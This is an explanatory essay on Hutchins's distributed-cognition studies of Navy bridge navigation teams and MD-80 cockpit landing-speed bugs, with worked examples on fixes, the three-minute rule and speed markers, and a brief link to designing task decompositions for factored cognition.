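# Ship navigation and airline cockpits as systems that compute: the field studies, and whether such divisions of work can be designed

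## What did these studies look at, and what does it mean for a crew to compute?

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats a group of people and their tools as one system that processes information. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego, developed it from fieldwork on US Navy ships, where he watched teams of sailors work out the ship's position near land, and in airliners, where he watched pilots look up, set and use the speeds they need for landing. In both settings, several people and instruments share the work, yet the crew as a whole nearly always gets its answer. The fieldwork therefore bears on the general question of whether someone can design such a division of thinking in advance or whether it has to develop through long use.

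### The fieldwork

According to his page at UC San Diego, Hutchins wrote his first book about reasoning in public litigation, then built a model of traditional Micronesian navigation from published accounts before going to work for the Navy. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to find out what the operators of its steam plant knew. Hutchins (1995) recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* that he spent the last day on the bridge, where he became interested in the navigation team. The project began in earnest in the summer of 1984, when the Navy's personnel research centre in San Diego let him study whatever he liked. He set out to study how individuals think in their natural surroundings, and realised only after his first study period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over the team.

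The book follows one ship, an amphibious helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. The names of the ship and crew are pseudonyms, but the conversations are real, and Hutchins transcribed them from audio recordings. Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that they took notes on every ship they visited, made extensive audio recordings on two, and recorded audio and video on another. A thread on the gCaptain mariners' forum offers a small outside check. It is titled *The Technology of Team Navigation*, after an earlier chapter by Hutchins on the same work. The poster found the chapter true to Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987, but noted that it leaves out a second team, which plots the ship's position by radar at the same time. This is one person's recollection, but the omission matters for judging how safe the arrangement was, because the bridge team was not the only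 one tracking the ship's position.

By November 1988 Hutchins had completed a first analysis of the movable markers that pilots set on the airspeed dial, and from 1989 commercial aviation was his main field of research. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* reports that he observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit over about six years, on old and new aircraft and with US and foreign airlines. He held a commercial pilot's certificate, completed the transition course for the Boeing 747-400, and analysed audio and video of crews flying simulators. Instead of transcripts like those in his ship studies, he gives a "somewhat stylized account" of how the crew of a mid-sized jet, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, handles its landing speeds, because he saw no way to present real recordings without overwhelming readers who do not fly. A later article, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related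 events)*, criticises his account for not fully describing the cockpit as a whole.

Ethnography is the study of what people do by spending time among them. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, call their version cognitive ethnography. They study events and how people use what they know, and they insist that the researcher learn the trade, since someone who cannot read a chart will miss most of what happens when a crew uses one. This kind of work is good at establishing that something happens and how. If a recording shows one sailor reading out a number, a second repeating it and a third plotting it, then the crew passed the number along that way, whatever the manual prescribes.

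Field observation is much weaker on how often things happen, what would have happened under another arrangement, and what goes on in people's heads. Hutchins reports that he never saw a crew fail to compute and set its landing speeds. But even if his flights were a random sample, 100 flights without a failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent, which is far too high for an error that can kill everyone on board. He has other grounds for calling failures extremely rare, since regulations and airline policy require the procedure. He also concedes that he can't know how long, or how well, the pilots themselves remember the speeds. Hollan and colleagues admit that observation sometimes provides too little evidence to constrain the inferences, and they propose adding experiments modelled on the natural setting.

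The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out a different limit in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a hostile review of the book. He objects that Hutchins checked his claims on one task aboard a couple of ships of one navy, and that common sense would have predicted most of the findings. This is a fair complaint against any large theory of how groups think. It has less force against the more modest claim that a division of thinking can work in the way Hutchins describes, because one well-recorded case is enough to show that.

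### From the single mind to the crew

Cognitive scientists ordinarily study individuals. They ask how a person represents information internally and what processes transform those representations, and they use the answers to explain what the person does. They can't see mental representations, so they have to infer them from behaviour in carefully designed experiments. Hutchins asks the same questions about the whole crew together with its charts, dials, logs and spoken words. One advantage is that a researcher can observe many of the representations in this larger system directly, for example by photographing the chart and recording what the crew says.

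Hutchins makes this change because groups can have abilities, and failings, that nobody could predict from their members individually. This is well known for physical work, where the division of labour decides much of what a group can achieve, and he argues that it is also true of mental work. Charles Bazerman writes in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) that the *Palau*'s navigation team has up to ten people when the ship is near land, and that none of them is ever aware of everything going on. A study of only the best navigator aboard would miss most of how the ship's position gets onto the chart.

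Hollan and colleagues describe how thinking can spread in several ways at once. It can be spread across the members of a group, between a person's mind and something outside it (as when someone counts on their fingers), and through time, when the product of earlier work changes what a later person has to do. They do not claim that the group is always the right unit to study. Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, says that the boundary of what is studied should depend on the phenomenon. For some questions it belongs at the skull, and for others even a whole person is too large a unit.

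### What the computing consists of

His account relies mainly on three terms, which a household job can introduce. Two people want a shelf for an alcove. One holds a steel tape across the gap and calls out "eighty-four". The other writes 84 on an envelope, takes it to the garage, measures that length along a plank, marks it in pencil and saws.

The width of the alcove appears in this story as a place on the tape, a spoken word, two digits on paper and a pencil mark on wood. Each is a *representational state*, meaning the condition of something that carries information. The states differ in useful ways. The digits will still be there next week for anyone to check, but the spoken word is gone in a second.

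*Propagation* is the passing of information from one carrier to the next, often in a changed form. Here a length becomes a number, and in the garage the number becomes a length again. For Hutchins, propagation is the computation itself. If the person with the envelope mishears "eighty-four" as "eighty-five", the shelf will not fit, and we can trace the error to that exact step.

The two people, the tape, the envelope, the pencil and the skill of reading a scale form a *functional system*, a temporary combination of people, skills and tools that carries out a task. Hutchins took the term from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. The parts can vary while the task stays the same. Without the envelope, the second person would have had to remember the number on the way to the garage. That would have been a different functional system with a different weak point, but it would have produced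 the same shelf.

Navigators have a trick that shows the same thing in a real trade. To find the ship's speed, a navigator takes two positions plotted three minutes apart. He spans the distance between them with a pair of dividers, carries the dividers to the yard scale on the chart, and reads off, say, 1,500 yards. He ignores the last two zeros, and the speed is 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). It works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile, so that

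distance in yards ÷ 100 ≈ speed in knots.

A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so the answer is a little over 1 percent too high. Speed is distance divided by time, but the navigator never divides anything. He turns the distance between two marks on the chart into a distance between two steel points, then a place on a scale, then a number. In 2010, Hutchins criticized his earlier treatment of this example for saying little about the navigator's eyes and nothing about his hands, although a practised hand can feel that a span is unusually wide.

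A crew computes, in this sense, when physical states in its workplace stand for quantities and its routines turn the states that stand for the inputs into one that stands for the answer. This claim does not require the crew to have a mind of its own. It also does not require a theory of what happens inside the individual sailor, and Hutchins does not commit himself to one.

Some readers doubt that the claim adds anything. Shalizi thinks the facts fit ordinary cognitive science, with the crew as a special environment for individual problem-solvers. He sees the chart as an external aid for the sailor in charge, not as an internal representation belonging to the ship. Graham Button, who studied work practices at Xerox, thinks the computational picture is wrong even for single minds. In his *Book Review*, Button (1997) argues that one could remove the computational vocabulary from the book without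 weakening its description of how sailors navigate. Both value the ethnography itself. Shalizi's objection matters little for deciding how to divide work, since that only requires tracing what each person received, did and passed on, whoever the representation belongs to. Button's objection is harder to answer, because if the vocabulary only redescribes what the sailors do, there is no reason to learn it.

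### Marr's three levels, applied to a team

The best reply to Button is that the vocabulary lets us compare different ways of doing the same task. For this, Hutchins drew on David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and argued that any information-processing system should be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and what conditions a right answer must meet. The level of representation and algorithm covers the form in which the system holds information and the procedure by which it changes that information. The implementational level covers the physical things that do the job. In the alcove example, the computational level is the requirement that the plank be as long as the gap is wide. A written number of centimetres is one representation. A stick cut to fit the gap and laid against the plank is another, and it involves no numbers. Whether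 the tape is steel or cloth is a matter of implementation.

At the computational level, navigation means combining constraints. One sighting of a known landmark puts the ship somewhere on a line, called a line of position, and a second sighting gives another line. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a UC San Diego course guide to the book, explains that only the point where the two lines cross satisfies both constraints. Hutchins claims that a single description at this level covers every known technical form of human navigation.

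Western and Micronesian navigation differ at the lower of Marr's levels. Western navigators use a chart with a fixed grid, on which the ship moves. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Micronesian navigators treat the vessel as stationary and the islands as moving around it, and they still make landfall. With Marr's levels, we can see that the two practices meet the same constraints by different means, even though a plain description of them would have almost nothing in common. We can also see that the Western means developed through a history that could have gone differently.

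Hutchins then adds that the way a team is built also defines each member's job. Suppose one sailor on the bridge has to write down each bearing (the direction of a landmark) as it comes in. This is part of the team's implementation, or how the team happens to be built, but it is also the specification of the sailor's job. He still has to find his own procedure for meeting it, such as muttering the digits until he has them on paper. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3* asks students in what sense the implementation of the whole is the computational level for the individual. Hutchins makes the same observation about the cockpit, where tracing how the speeds pass from printed card to voice to dial gives a more exact list of the pilots' mental tasks than the procedures in the manual do. Whoever or whatever process divides the work therefore also sets the problems that each person has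 to solve.

### Designed or evolved

A *decomposition* is a way to split a task into parts that different people, tools or programs carry out, and to combine the results. It is *designed* if someone worked it out from a description of the task before putting it to use. It is *evolved* if people arrived at it through many local changes, keeping the ones that worked, without anyone planning the whole.

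Regulations and standardised training govern much of what a Navy bridge team does, alongside habits local to the ship. Shalizi describes the social system aboard as designed, and redesigned over several centuries. Hutchins took a different view, largely because of what he recorded when the *Palau* lost its gyrocompass, the instrument that shows true north. The team reorganised its work, but in his analysis, as UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8* summarises it, no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes. His account differs from the common-sense belief that organisations change because people redesign them.

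The two views can be reconciled, because a whole can evolve even when every part of it was designed. Most old towns grew this way, from houses that were individually planned without any plan for the town. Seifert and Hutchins found something similar on the bridge. Newcomers start with the simplest work, taking sightings, and move up over the years to recording and plotting. Information passes through these jobs in the same order, so the person who receives a suspicious number has usually done the job that produced it and has a good idea of what may have gone wrong. There are obvious reasons to start novices on easy tasks and to take sightings before plotting. The match between the two orders helps the team catch its errors, but apparently nobody intended it. The word "apparently" is Seifert and Hutchins's, and it matters because they don't report looking for the Navy's own reasons.

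In the cockpit, pilots use the width of a marker on the dial to judge whether they are within five knots of their target speed. When Hutchins asked engineers at Boeing about that width, they told him they had made the marker wide enough for pilots to find easily but not so wide that it hid more than one large tick mark.

The answer matters to people who hope to use factored cognition, which means splitting hard reasoning into small subtasks, each done by a person or a language model with little knowledge of the whole. If someone can design a good division from a description of the task, they need to find the right design. But if good divisions come only from long use, a new kind of task has no such history to draw on.

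## How does a navy team work out where the ship is?

For most of a voyage, one sailor does all the navigating on a Navy ship. Near land, the ship has little room to manoeuvre and needs its position much more often. Seifert and Hutchins explain that this work may exceed what any individual can do, so a team takes over. The Navy calls this arrangement Sea and Anchor Detail. The team repeats a round of sighting, reporting, recording and plotting about every three minutes. The position this produces is called a fix, and Hutchins calls each round a fix cycle.

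*Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a University of St Andrews summary of the case, places the team in four connected areas: the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting position on each side of the ship. Someone at a sighting position can see the shore but not the chart. The person drawing on the chart works from numbers that others read off.

### One bearing, from landmark to chart

Take a lighthouse to the north-east of the ship. Its true bearing, which is its direction measured clockwise from true north, is 045°.

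Before measuring this bearing, the bearing taker, a sailor on one wing of the bridge, hears over the phone circuit which landmark to use. He then has to find it on the shore from its name or a short description, which can be hard. In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour recalls a recurring quarrel on small sailing boats, in which the navigator below insists that there is a tower to starboard and the skipper on deck can see only a slim rock. Bazerman lists matching names to objects among the few things that the bearing taker must do in his head.

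The bearing taker looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale that the gyrocompass keeps lined up with true north. He centres the lighthouse in the sight and reads the scale when someone on the circuit calls the moment for the fix. The reading turns a physical direction, the way the sight is pointing, into a number. A contributor to the gCaptain thread *One Knot (could have been) Equal about 1.5 Degrees* explains that Hutchins treats any such measurement as a conversion from analog to digital, and plotting as the conversion back. The bearing taker has to know his landmarks, the scale and when to speak, but he doesn't have to know where the ship is or even think of a reading such as 045 as a direction.

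He waits until nobody else is talking, then says the digits into the phone. The recorder on the bridge writes them in the bearing log and repeats them aloud for the plotter. The log lets the person reporting bearings and the plotter work at different speeds, since a written bearing can wait while the plotter finishes the previous line. The recorder must know which landmark each number belongs to, because if he writes a correct number beside the wrong name, the plotter will draw a wrong line.

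The plotter turns the number back into a direction with a one-armed protractor that sailors call a hoey. Hoey, in *Hoey Position Plotter*, describes a half-disc of clear celluloid with a jointed arm and a brake that holds the arm at its setting. The plotter sets the arm to 045 and lines up the disc's printed grid with any meridian (north–south line) on the chart. Then he slides the tool along until the edge of the arm touches the lighthouse, and draws a line. He does not need to work out the reverse direction, from the lighthouse to the ship, because a line at 045° is the same as a line at 225°. According to Hoey, the markings let the plotter set the angle without any calculation. The plotter still has to know which symbol on the chart is the lighthouse, how to line up the tool, and on which side of the lighthouse the ship must be.

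The plotter's accuracy depends partly on how he set up the table. *The American Practical Navigator*, the standard US handbook, describes the routine for a related tool, a plotting arm that keeps its angle as it moves. The plotter aligns the arm with a meridian and adjusts it to read 000.0°. He repeats this whenever the team changes charts, which he tapes in a stack in the order of the voyage so that each change is quick.

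### The triangle

The plotter draws a line on the chart for each of three landmarks. Two lines would give a position, but any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, even if one is wrong, so the plotter uses the third to check the other two.

A small example shows how the check works. Put the ship at the origin of a grid measured in yards. One landmark is 3,000 yards north, another is 3,000 yards east, and the lighthouse is 3,000 yards north and 3,000 yards east. If a landmark lies *a* yards east and *b* yards north of the origin, and its bearing is *θ*, then the ship's position (*x*, *y*) must satisfy

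(*a* − *x*) cos *θ* = (*b* − *y*) sin *θ*.

The correct bearings are 000°, 090° and 045°. The first gives *x* = 0, the second gives *y* = 0, and the line from the lighthouse passes through the same point. Each pencil line is the set of positions that satisfy one equation. The plotter finds the common solution by looking at where the lines cross, without anyone on the bridge solving the equations.

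Suppose that the bearing taker reads 050° for the lighthouse. The new line misses the ship's true position by about 370 yards. It crosses the north–south line 483 yards north of the ship and the east–west line 575 yards west of it. The three lines form a triangle on the chart, with sides of about 483, 575 and 751 yards, instead of meeting at a point. Seifert and Hutchins note that even good bearings leave a small triangle, so the plotter has to judge its size, and this one is far too big to ignore.

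The plotter cannot tell from the triangle which bearing is wrong. An error of 5° in the lighthouse bearing would produce it, as would an error of about 9° in the bearing of the eastern landmark or 11° in that of the northern one. Marking the middle of the triangle would also be a mistake, because the ship is at one corner, about 250 yards from the middle.

Some errors leave no triangle. Suppose the compass is off by 5°, so that all three readings are 5° too high, at 005°, 095° and 050°. In this layout the lines still meet at a single point, but that point is 370 yards from the ship. This happens because the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, so turning all the lines by the same angle only moves the crossing point around the circle. With most other layouts, a shared error does produce a triangle. How well the check works therefore depends on which landmarks the team uses, as well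 as on how carefully it reads them.

### From one fix to the next

While the plotter works, a sailor at the fathometer measures the depth of the water under the ship, and the team can compare it with the depth the chart gives for the new position. Hutchins also describes the team setting a "depth threshold detector", in which a sailor watches for a limit so that the others don't have to follow every reading. The navigator and his assistant supervise and compare the visual fix with radar and other sources. On some ships, an evaluator who takes no part in producing the fixes judges their quality. The people who check the fixes need wider knowledge than the bearing takers because they have to know what a plausible position looks like. They still get most of that knowledge from written data. Bazerman remarks that even the navigator, who knows the harbour and every job on the team, works mainly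 by inspecting charts and logs.

The ship has moved by the time the team accepts a fix. Taking the bearings, plotting them and passing on the result typically takes forty to sixty seconds, and a ship at 15 knots covers roughly 340 to 500 yards in that time. The officer directing the ship's movements needs to know where it is going, so the plotter extends the track forward from the fix. *Introduction to Marine Navigation* calls a position found this way, using only course and speed, a dead reckoning position. A position that also allows for current, wind and steering error is an estimated position.

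The plotter then uses the projected position to choose the next landmarks. They have to be visible from the wings and marked on the chart, and their lines should cross at wide angles. The reason for the last condition is in the numbers above. The bad lighthouse line was 370 yards out of place, and the distance by which it shifted each crossing was

370 ÷ sin(angle between the two lines).

The misread line met the northern landmark's line at 50° and the eastern landmark's line at 40°, so the crossings moved by 483 and 575 yards. If two lines met at only 10°, the same misreading would move their crossing by more than 2,100 yards. A plotter can look at the chart to see which landmarks are well spread, without calculating this each time. The landmarks' names then go out to the wings over the phone circuit, and the cycle starts again.

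### The three-minute rule

To project the track, the plotter needs the ship's speed. He gets it from the last two fixes with the three-minute rule, the trick of dividing the yards covered in three minutes by 100. The exact conversion shows how far off the trick is. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, the figure that Practical Sailor's *Time Check* uses, or about 2,025.3 yards. If the ship covers *D* yards between fixes, then

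speed in knots = (*D* ÷ 2,025.3) ÷ (1/20) = *D* ÷ 101.27.

The rule's answer is therefore about 1.3 percent too high, and a ship that it puts at 15 knots is really making 14.81.

The rule's error cancels out when the plotter projects the track for the next three minutes, because the plotter uses the same rule in reverse. If the ship covered 1,500 yards in the last three minutes, the rule gives a speed of 15 knots, then turns 15 knots back into 1,500 yards. The projection is right if the ship keeps the same speed. The error doesn't cancel if the speed comes from another source. A ship that truly makes 15 knots covers 1,519 yards in three minutes, so the rule puts it 19 yards short, which is less than a millimetre on a 1:20,000 chart.

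Practical Sailor works through an old method of measuring a boat's speed. A sailor drops a piece of wood from the bow of a 60-foot vessel and counts five seconds until it reaches the stern. That is 12 feet per second, 720 feet per minute and 43,200 feet per hour, and dividing by 6,076 gives 7.1 knots. The conversion takes four calculations because nobody chose the interval to suit the units. Ocean Navigator recommends a six-minute rule to small-boat sailors. Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so a boat making seven knots covers 0.7 nautical miles in that time. The navigator only has to move a decimal point, and this rule is exact. The Navy's version suits a team that takes a fix every three minutes and measures short distances in yards.

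Hutchins used this problem to make a point about tools in his 1990 chapter, *The Technology of Team Navigation*. AcaWiki's summary lists the ways of finding the speed that he compared, which differ a good deal in what they require of the navigator.

| Method | What the navigator does | What he has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra on paper | Converts yards to miles and minutes to hours, then divides | The formula, both conversions and how to divide |
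| Calculator | Sets up the same problem and keys it in | The formula and both conversions |
| Nautical slide rule | Sets distance against time on marked scales and reads off the speed | Which scale is which |
| Nomogram (a chart of printed scales) | Lays a straight edge across distance and time and reads where it cuts the speed scale | Which scale is which |
| Three-minute rule | Drops two zeros | That the fixes are three minutes apart |

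### Do the tools amplify the mind?

In Hutchins's view, such tools transform the navigator's task, moving it into "a domain where the answer or the path to the solution is apparent". He rejected the idea that they are amplifiers that make the navigator better at arithmetic.

The claim holds for the three-minute rule and the nomogram. An amplifier strengthens something a person is still doing, as a megaphone makes a shout louder. A tool that amplified the navigator's ability to divide would leave him dividing, only faster or more accurately. With the three-minute rule, he does no division beyond dropping the zeros. The nomogram is an even clearer case, because a sailor who cannot do long division can get the right speed by laying a straight edge across two marks, though his arithmetic is no better.

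It holds less well for the calculator, which does the arithmetic but still requires the navigator to remember the formula and the conversions and to decide what to divide by what. For someone unsure of the algebra, that was the hard part. The calculator is by far the most sophisticated device on the list, but it replaces less of the task than a printed sheet does because it has to work for any sum. The designer of the nomogram knew that the user would be relating distance, time and speed at sea, and could build that into the scales.

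The alidade is a partial exception to Hutchins's claim. Its telescope does amplify an ability the bearing taker already has, by letting him see further. Its compass scale fits the claim, because it replaces judging a direction with reading a number.

A transformed task can also help its user only to a limited extent. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice navigator at noon, with the ship already west of the harbour. Someone asked him how far west the ship should go if it was to be back by 1600. He set his dividers to the distance the ship could cover in an hour, stepped off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance, and marked the spot. Suppose the ship was 10 nautical miles out and making 10 knots. His mark would be 40 miles from the harbour, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900. The correct method subtracts the hour needed to return from the present position from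 the four hours available, and spends half of the remaining three going further west. The ship would then turn at 1330, 25 miles out, and be home at 1600. The novice used his dividers properly, and they made it easy to step off distances, but they did not help him see that he was solving the wrong problem.

The disagreement over the word "amplify" is partly about whose ability is meant. Hutchins writes in his introduction that a person working with a tool has cognitive properties "radically different" from those of the person alone. Someone who says that the nomogram amplifies the navigator may only mean that the two together can do more, and Hutchins would agree. His version adds a practical question to ask about any tool, namely what the user still has to do. His evidence that the remaining task is easier is a comparison of steps like the one in the table. It would take an experiment to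 find out how much time each method saves, or how often navigators get it wrong. For the speed problem, the differences are large enough that few people would need an experiment to accept that the task is easier. Ocean Navigator advises sailors entering harbour that the six-minute rule is better than struggling to find the calculator.

### One watchstander or a whole team

The lone watchstander uses the same chart and geometry. He picks three landmarks, goes out to the bridge wing, sights them one after another, takes the bearings back to the chart and plots them. He has learned the order of the steps. Nobody has to tell him when to plot, because he knows he has just finished sighting.

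The watchstander can only do one thing at a time, and the ship keeps moving while he works. Suppose the ship in the example is steaming north at 15 knots. He sights the eastern landmark at 090°, then needs 57 seconds to cross to the other wing, sight the landmark to the north, and come back for the lighthouse. By then the ship has moved 483 yards, and the lighthouse really does bear 050°. When he plots his three bearings, he gets exactly the triangle that the misreading produced, although he has made no mistake. A few hundred yards matter little offshore, where he can take his time, but in a harbour channel they could put the ship on the wrong side of a buoy.

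A team can avoid most of this delay. Two bearing takers wait with their landmarks in view, and both take sightings when they hear the call. The fathometer operator measures the depth at the same moment. Once the bearing takers have reported, they can look for the next landmarks while the plotter is still drawing. Dividing the work also lets newcomers help long before they can run a plot.

The team can carry out the steps in the right order without any member knowing the whole sequence, because each person waits for a cue from someone else. The recorder writes when he hears a bearing, and the plotter draws when he hears the recorder. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 4* compares this to a production system, a program made up of separate rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Such a program can reliably carry out a long sequence even though no single rule contains it. On the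 bridge, the rules would be roughly: if you hear the call, read your scale; if you hear a bearing, write it down and repeat it; if you have three lines, judge the triangle.

Sailors do not keep strictly to their own rules. According to AcaWiki's summary, Hutchins found that the actual division of labour differed greatly from the official one because people constantly helped each other. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* reports that the division of tasks can also vary with who is on watch, the weather and the distance from land. Hutchins calls the team members a "flexible connective tissue" that keeps information moving when something interferes. If a bearing fails to arrive, a recorder will ask for it, whereas a program with a rule to wait for the bearing will wait forever.

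The team is faster than a lone watchstander, but its members must do extra work to coordinate. They have to announce the moment of the fix, describe landmarks so that people who cannot see the chart will recognise them, and repeat numbers back. The recorder's job exists mainly because different people read the bearings and plot them. All of this talk goes over a shared circuit, so the bearing takers must wait for one another, and the whole cycle can go no faster than its slowest step. Hutchins also reports that in his computer simulations of communicating groups, which used small neural networks, more communication sometimes made the group do worse.

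Another drawback is that each person has to care about a task whose purpose he may barely see. Bazerman points out that a bearing taker's readings don't serve his own needs or curiosity, but everyone's safety depends on his taking them properly whatever his mood. Bazerman doubts that military discipline alone explains why this works, because merchant and yacht crews also navigate in teams.

Even a good rule may stop working when several people have to follow it. Some bearings change much faster than others. In the first minute of the run north at 15 knots, the bearing of the landmark dead ahead does not change, the lighthouse's changes by about 5°, and that of the landmark directly to the side, which sailors call a beam bearing, changes by nearly 10°. The beam bearing therefore has to be taken as close as possible to the moment of the fix. For one person, this is simple advice about what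 to look at first. The team has two bearing takers for three landmarks, so one of them has to make two sightings, and people no longer sight in the same order as they report. If a bearing taker puts off a beam sighting until his turn to report, the bearing will be wrong by a degree after about six seconds. Hutchins recorded this kind of trouble in the *Palau*'s team and describes it as a failure to uncouple "shoot" (sight) and "report".

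He uses the episode to show why concepts that organise one person's actions are often hard to apply to a group. It also shows a risk in designing a team by listing the steps a single expert follows and giving each step to a different person. The list would leave out waiting one's turn to speak, and it would not separate sighting from reporting, because they were never separate acts for the expert.

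## How does an airline cockpit remember its landing speeds?

A bridge team needs each fix for only a few minutes, but an airline crew works out its landing speeds once, about half an hour before touchdown, and uses them later, when both pilots are much busier. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins follows those speeds through the cockpit of an MD-80. He argues that the cockpit as a whole literally remembers them, and that the pilots' own memories are only one part of the process.

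### Why wing settings and speeds have to match

Designers shape an airliner's wing for fast flight, and at low speed that shape cannot produce enough lift. The aircraft therefore has slats, which extend from the front edge of the wing, and flaps, which extend from the back edge. Both enlarge the wing and increase the lift it gives at any speed. In steady flight the lift has to balance the weight, so that roughly

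*W* = *k* × *S* × *C* × *V*²,

where *W* is the weight, *S* the area of the wing, *C* a measure of how much lift its shape yields, *V* the speed on the dial and *k* a constant. When *V* falls, *S* × *C* has to rise. A wing of a given shape can supply only so much, and below a certain speed it stalls. The stall comes on abruptly and the aircraft loses height, which is very dangerous near the ground.

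Each setting of the slats and flaps therefore has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which keeps a reasonable margin above the stall. These are the speeds on Hutchins's example card for an aircraft weighing 122,000 lb. The last column gives the speeds the crew marks on the airspeed dial.

| Setting | Minimum manoeuvring speed (knots) | Vref, the landing reference speed (knots) | Marked on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
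| Slats in, no flaps | 227 | – | 227 |
| Slats out, no flaps | 177 | – | 177 |
| Slats out, flaps 11° | 155 | – | – |
| Slats out, flaps 15° | 152 | – | 152 |
| Slats out, flaps 28° | 142 | 132 | – |
| Slats out, flaps 40° | 137 | 128 | 128 |

If 227 knots for the clean wing and 137 knots for the fully extended wing leave the same margin above the stall, the extended wing gives about 2.7 times as much lift as the clean wing at the same speed, since (227 ÷ 137)² ≈ 2.7.

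Extending slats and flaps early, while the aircraft is still flying fast, puts heavy loads on them. Hutchins quotes an airline manual that instructs crews to extend them near the minimum speed for the current setting. The pilots therefore have to make each change within a limited range of speeds as the aircraft slows.

The speeds also depend on weight. Embry-Riddle's textbook chapter *Determination of Airspeed* lists weight, airspeed and altitude as the factors that determine lift and drag. In the equation above, the required speed for any one setting grows with the square root of the weight. An MD-80 at 100,000 lb would need a Vref of about 116 knots with full flaps, 12 knots less than the same aircraft at 122,000 lb. Pilots therefore can't learn one set of speeds and use it on every flight. Hutchins remarks that the task would be much simpler if weight were not a factor.

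Vref is a compromise between flying safely and stopping within the runway. The aircraft needs enough speed to stay well clear of a stall, respond well to the controls, and climb away if the crew has to abandon the landing. But more speed also means more energy for the brakes to absorb after touchdown. That energy grows with the square of the speed, so it is about 16 percent higher when landing at 138 knots instead of 128.

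### From the weight display to the dial

Two pilots share the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft. The pilot not flying, whom airlines now usually call the pilot monitoring, talks to air traffic control, operates the aircraft's systems and reads the checklists. Each pilot has a full set of flight instruments, including an airspeed dial.

The pilot not flying prepares the speeds after the descent begins and before the aircraft passes 18,000 feet. This is usually 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew can predict the landing weight accurately and isn't yet busy. He reads the aircraft's current weight from a display on the centre panel, which in Hutchins's illustration shows 121,600 lb. He then opens a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 lb, to the card for 122,000 lb. By the square-root rule, one card's difference changes Vref by only about a knot, so the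 nearest card is close enough.

He props the open booklet where both pilots can see it, normally a few inches below the weight display. Then he reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot slides four black markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of his own dial until they point to 227, 177, 152 and 128.

Crews in other cockpits keep track of landing speeds with different tools. Hutchins mentions that some look up the speeds in a table in the operations manual and write them in grease pencil on a plastic card, or on any flight paperwork at hand. Crews with a flight management computer can read the speeds from its screen.

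The aircraft slows in stages. It has to be at or below 250 knots before it descends through 10,000 feet, mainly to give the pilots time to see the small aircraft that fly lower down. At about 7,000 feet above the airfield, the crew starts slowing to speeds that need slats and flaps. When the airspeed needle nears the bug at 227 knots, the pilot flying calls for "Flaps 0", which means slats out and flaps still in. The pilot not flying moves a handle to the matching label, and the slats extend. The crew repeats this at the other bugs.

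On the final approach, the pilot not flying reads the checklist item on instruments and bugs. Each pilot compares his own bugs with the other's and with the card, then reports that they are set and cross-checked. At about 1,000 feet the crew selects the landing flaps, either 28° or 40°. At 500 feet the pilot not flying calls out the height, the speed relative to the target and the rate of descent. "Plus four, seven down" means four knots fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. From then on, he speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target.

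### How the pilots' task changes along the way

The relation between weight and speed has to hold for as long as the aircraft is in service, and the printed booklet, which Hutchins calls a long-term memory, stores it for that long. The crew cannot alter the numbers, and if someone mislays the booklet, the tables in the operations manual serve as a backup.

Choosing a card replaces a calculation with a search. The pilot matches the weight on a display with the weight on a page, without needing to know how speed depends on weight or even which weights have cards. Each card lists both a weight and its speeds, so a pilot who picks the right weight also gets the right speeds. The open page also records his choice, so ten minutes later either pilot can compare the weight he chose with the display just above.

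The spoken numbers last only as long as it takes to say them, so the other pilot has to be listening. But he can hear them while looking at something else, which helps during a descent, when pilots have plenty to look at and often little to listen to.

Setting the bugs strains a pilot's short-term memory more than any other step. He has to hold a number in mind, find its place on a scale where many of the marks have no printed figure, and slide the bug there. He can set one speed at a time, or read all four first and hold twelve digits in mind while handling the small markers. Hutchins cites other researchers' findings that similar tasks easily disturb this kind of memory and that swapped digits are probably the most common mistake. The card makers print the frequently used speeds in larger type and box the Vref values to make them easier to find.

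Once the bugs are in place, the pilot hardly needs the numbers. As the aircraft slows, he looks at whether the needle is close to a marker, instead of having to recall that the next change comes at 177, read the needle, and compare the two. Hutchins describes the pilots as seeing the dial divided into regions. Between 227 and 177 the aircraft needs its slats out, from 177 to 152 it needs flaps at 11° or 15°, from 152 to 128 it needs flaps at 28° or 40°, and speeds below 128 are dangerous.

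The four bugs on the dial look alike and have no labels, and two of the settings on the card, flaps 11° and flaps 28°, have no bug. So the pilot still has to know which change belongs to which bug. That knowledge stays the same from one flight to the next, whereas the speeds vary with the plane's weight.

The crew also looks up the speeds and carefully sets the bugs on the dial before the approach, when it has attention to spare, so that only a quick visual judgement is left for the approach itself. The bugs stay where they were set even if a radio call or an argument about the weather makes someone forget the numbers.

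### The salmon bug

Each dial also has an internal orange marker, which pilots call the salmon bug. It shows the speed the crew has set for the autothrottle or the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering. Both pilots use this speed as their target on the final approach.

The pilot not flying has to know whether the aircraft is more than five knots from that target. He can tell by looking at the base of the salmon bug, which is about ten knots wide on this part of the scale and so covers five knots on either side of the target. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within limits. He doesn't have to read the speed and subtract, although the procedure suggests that he does.

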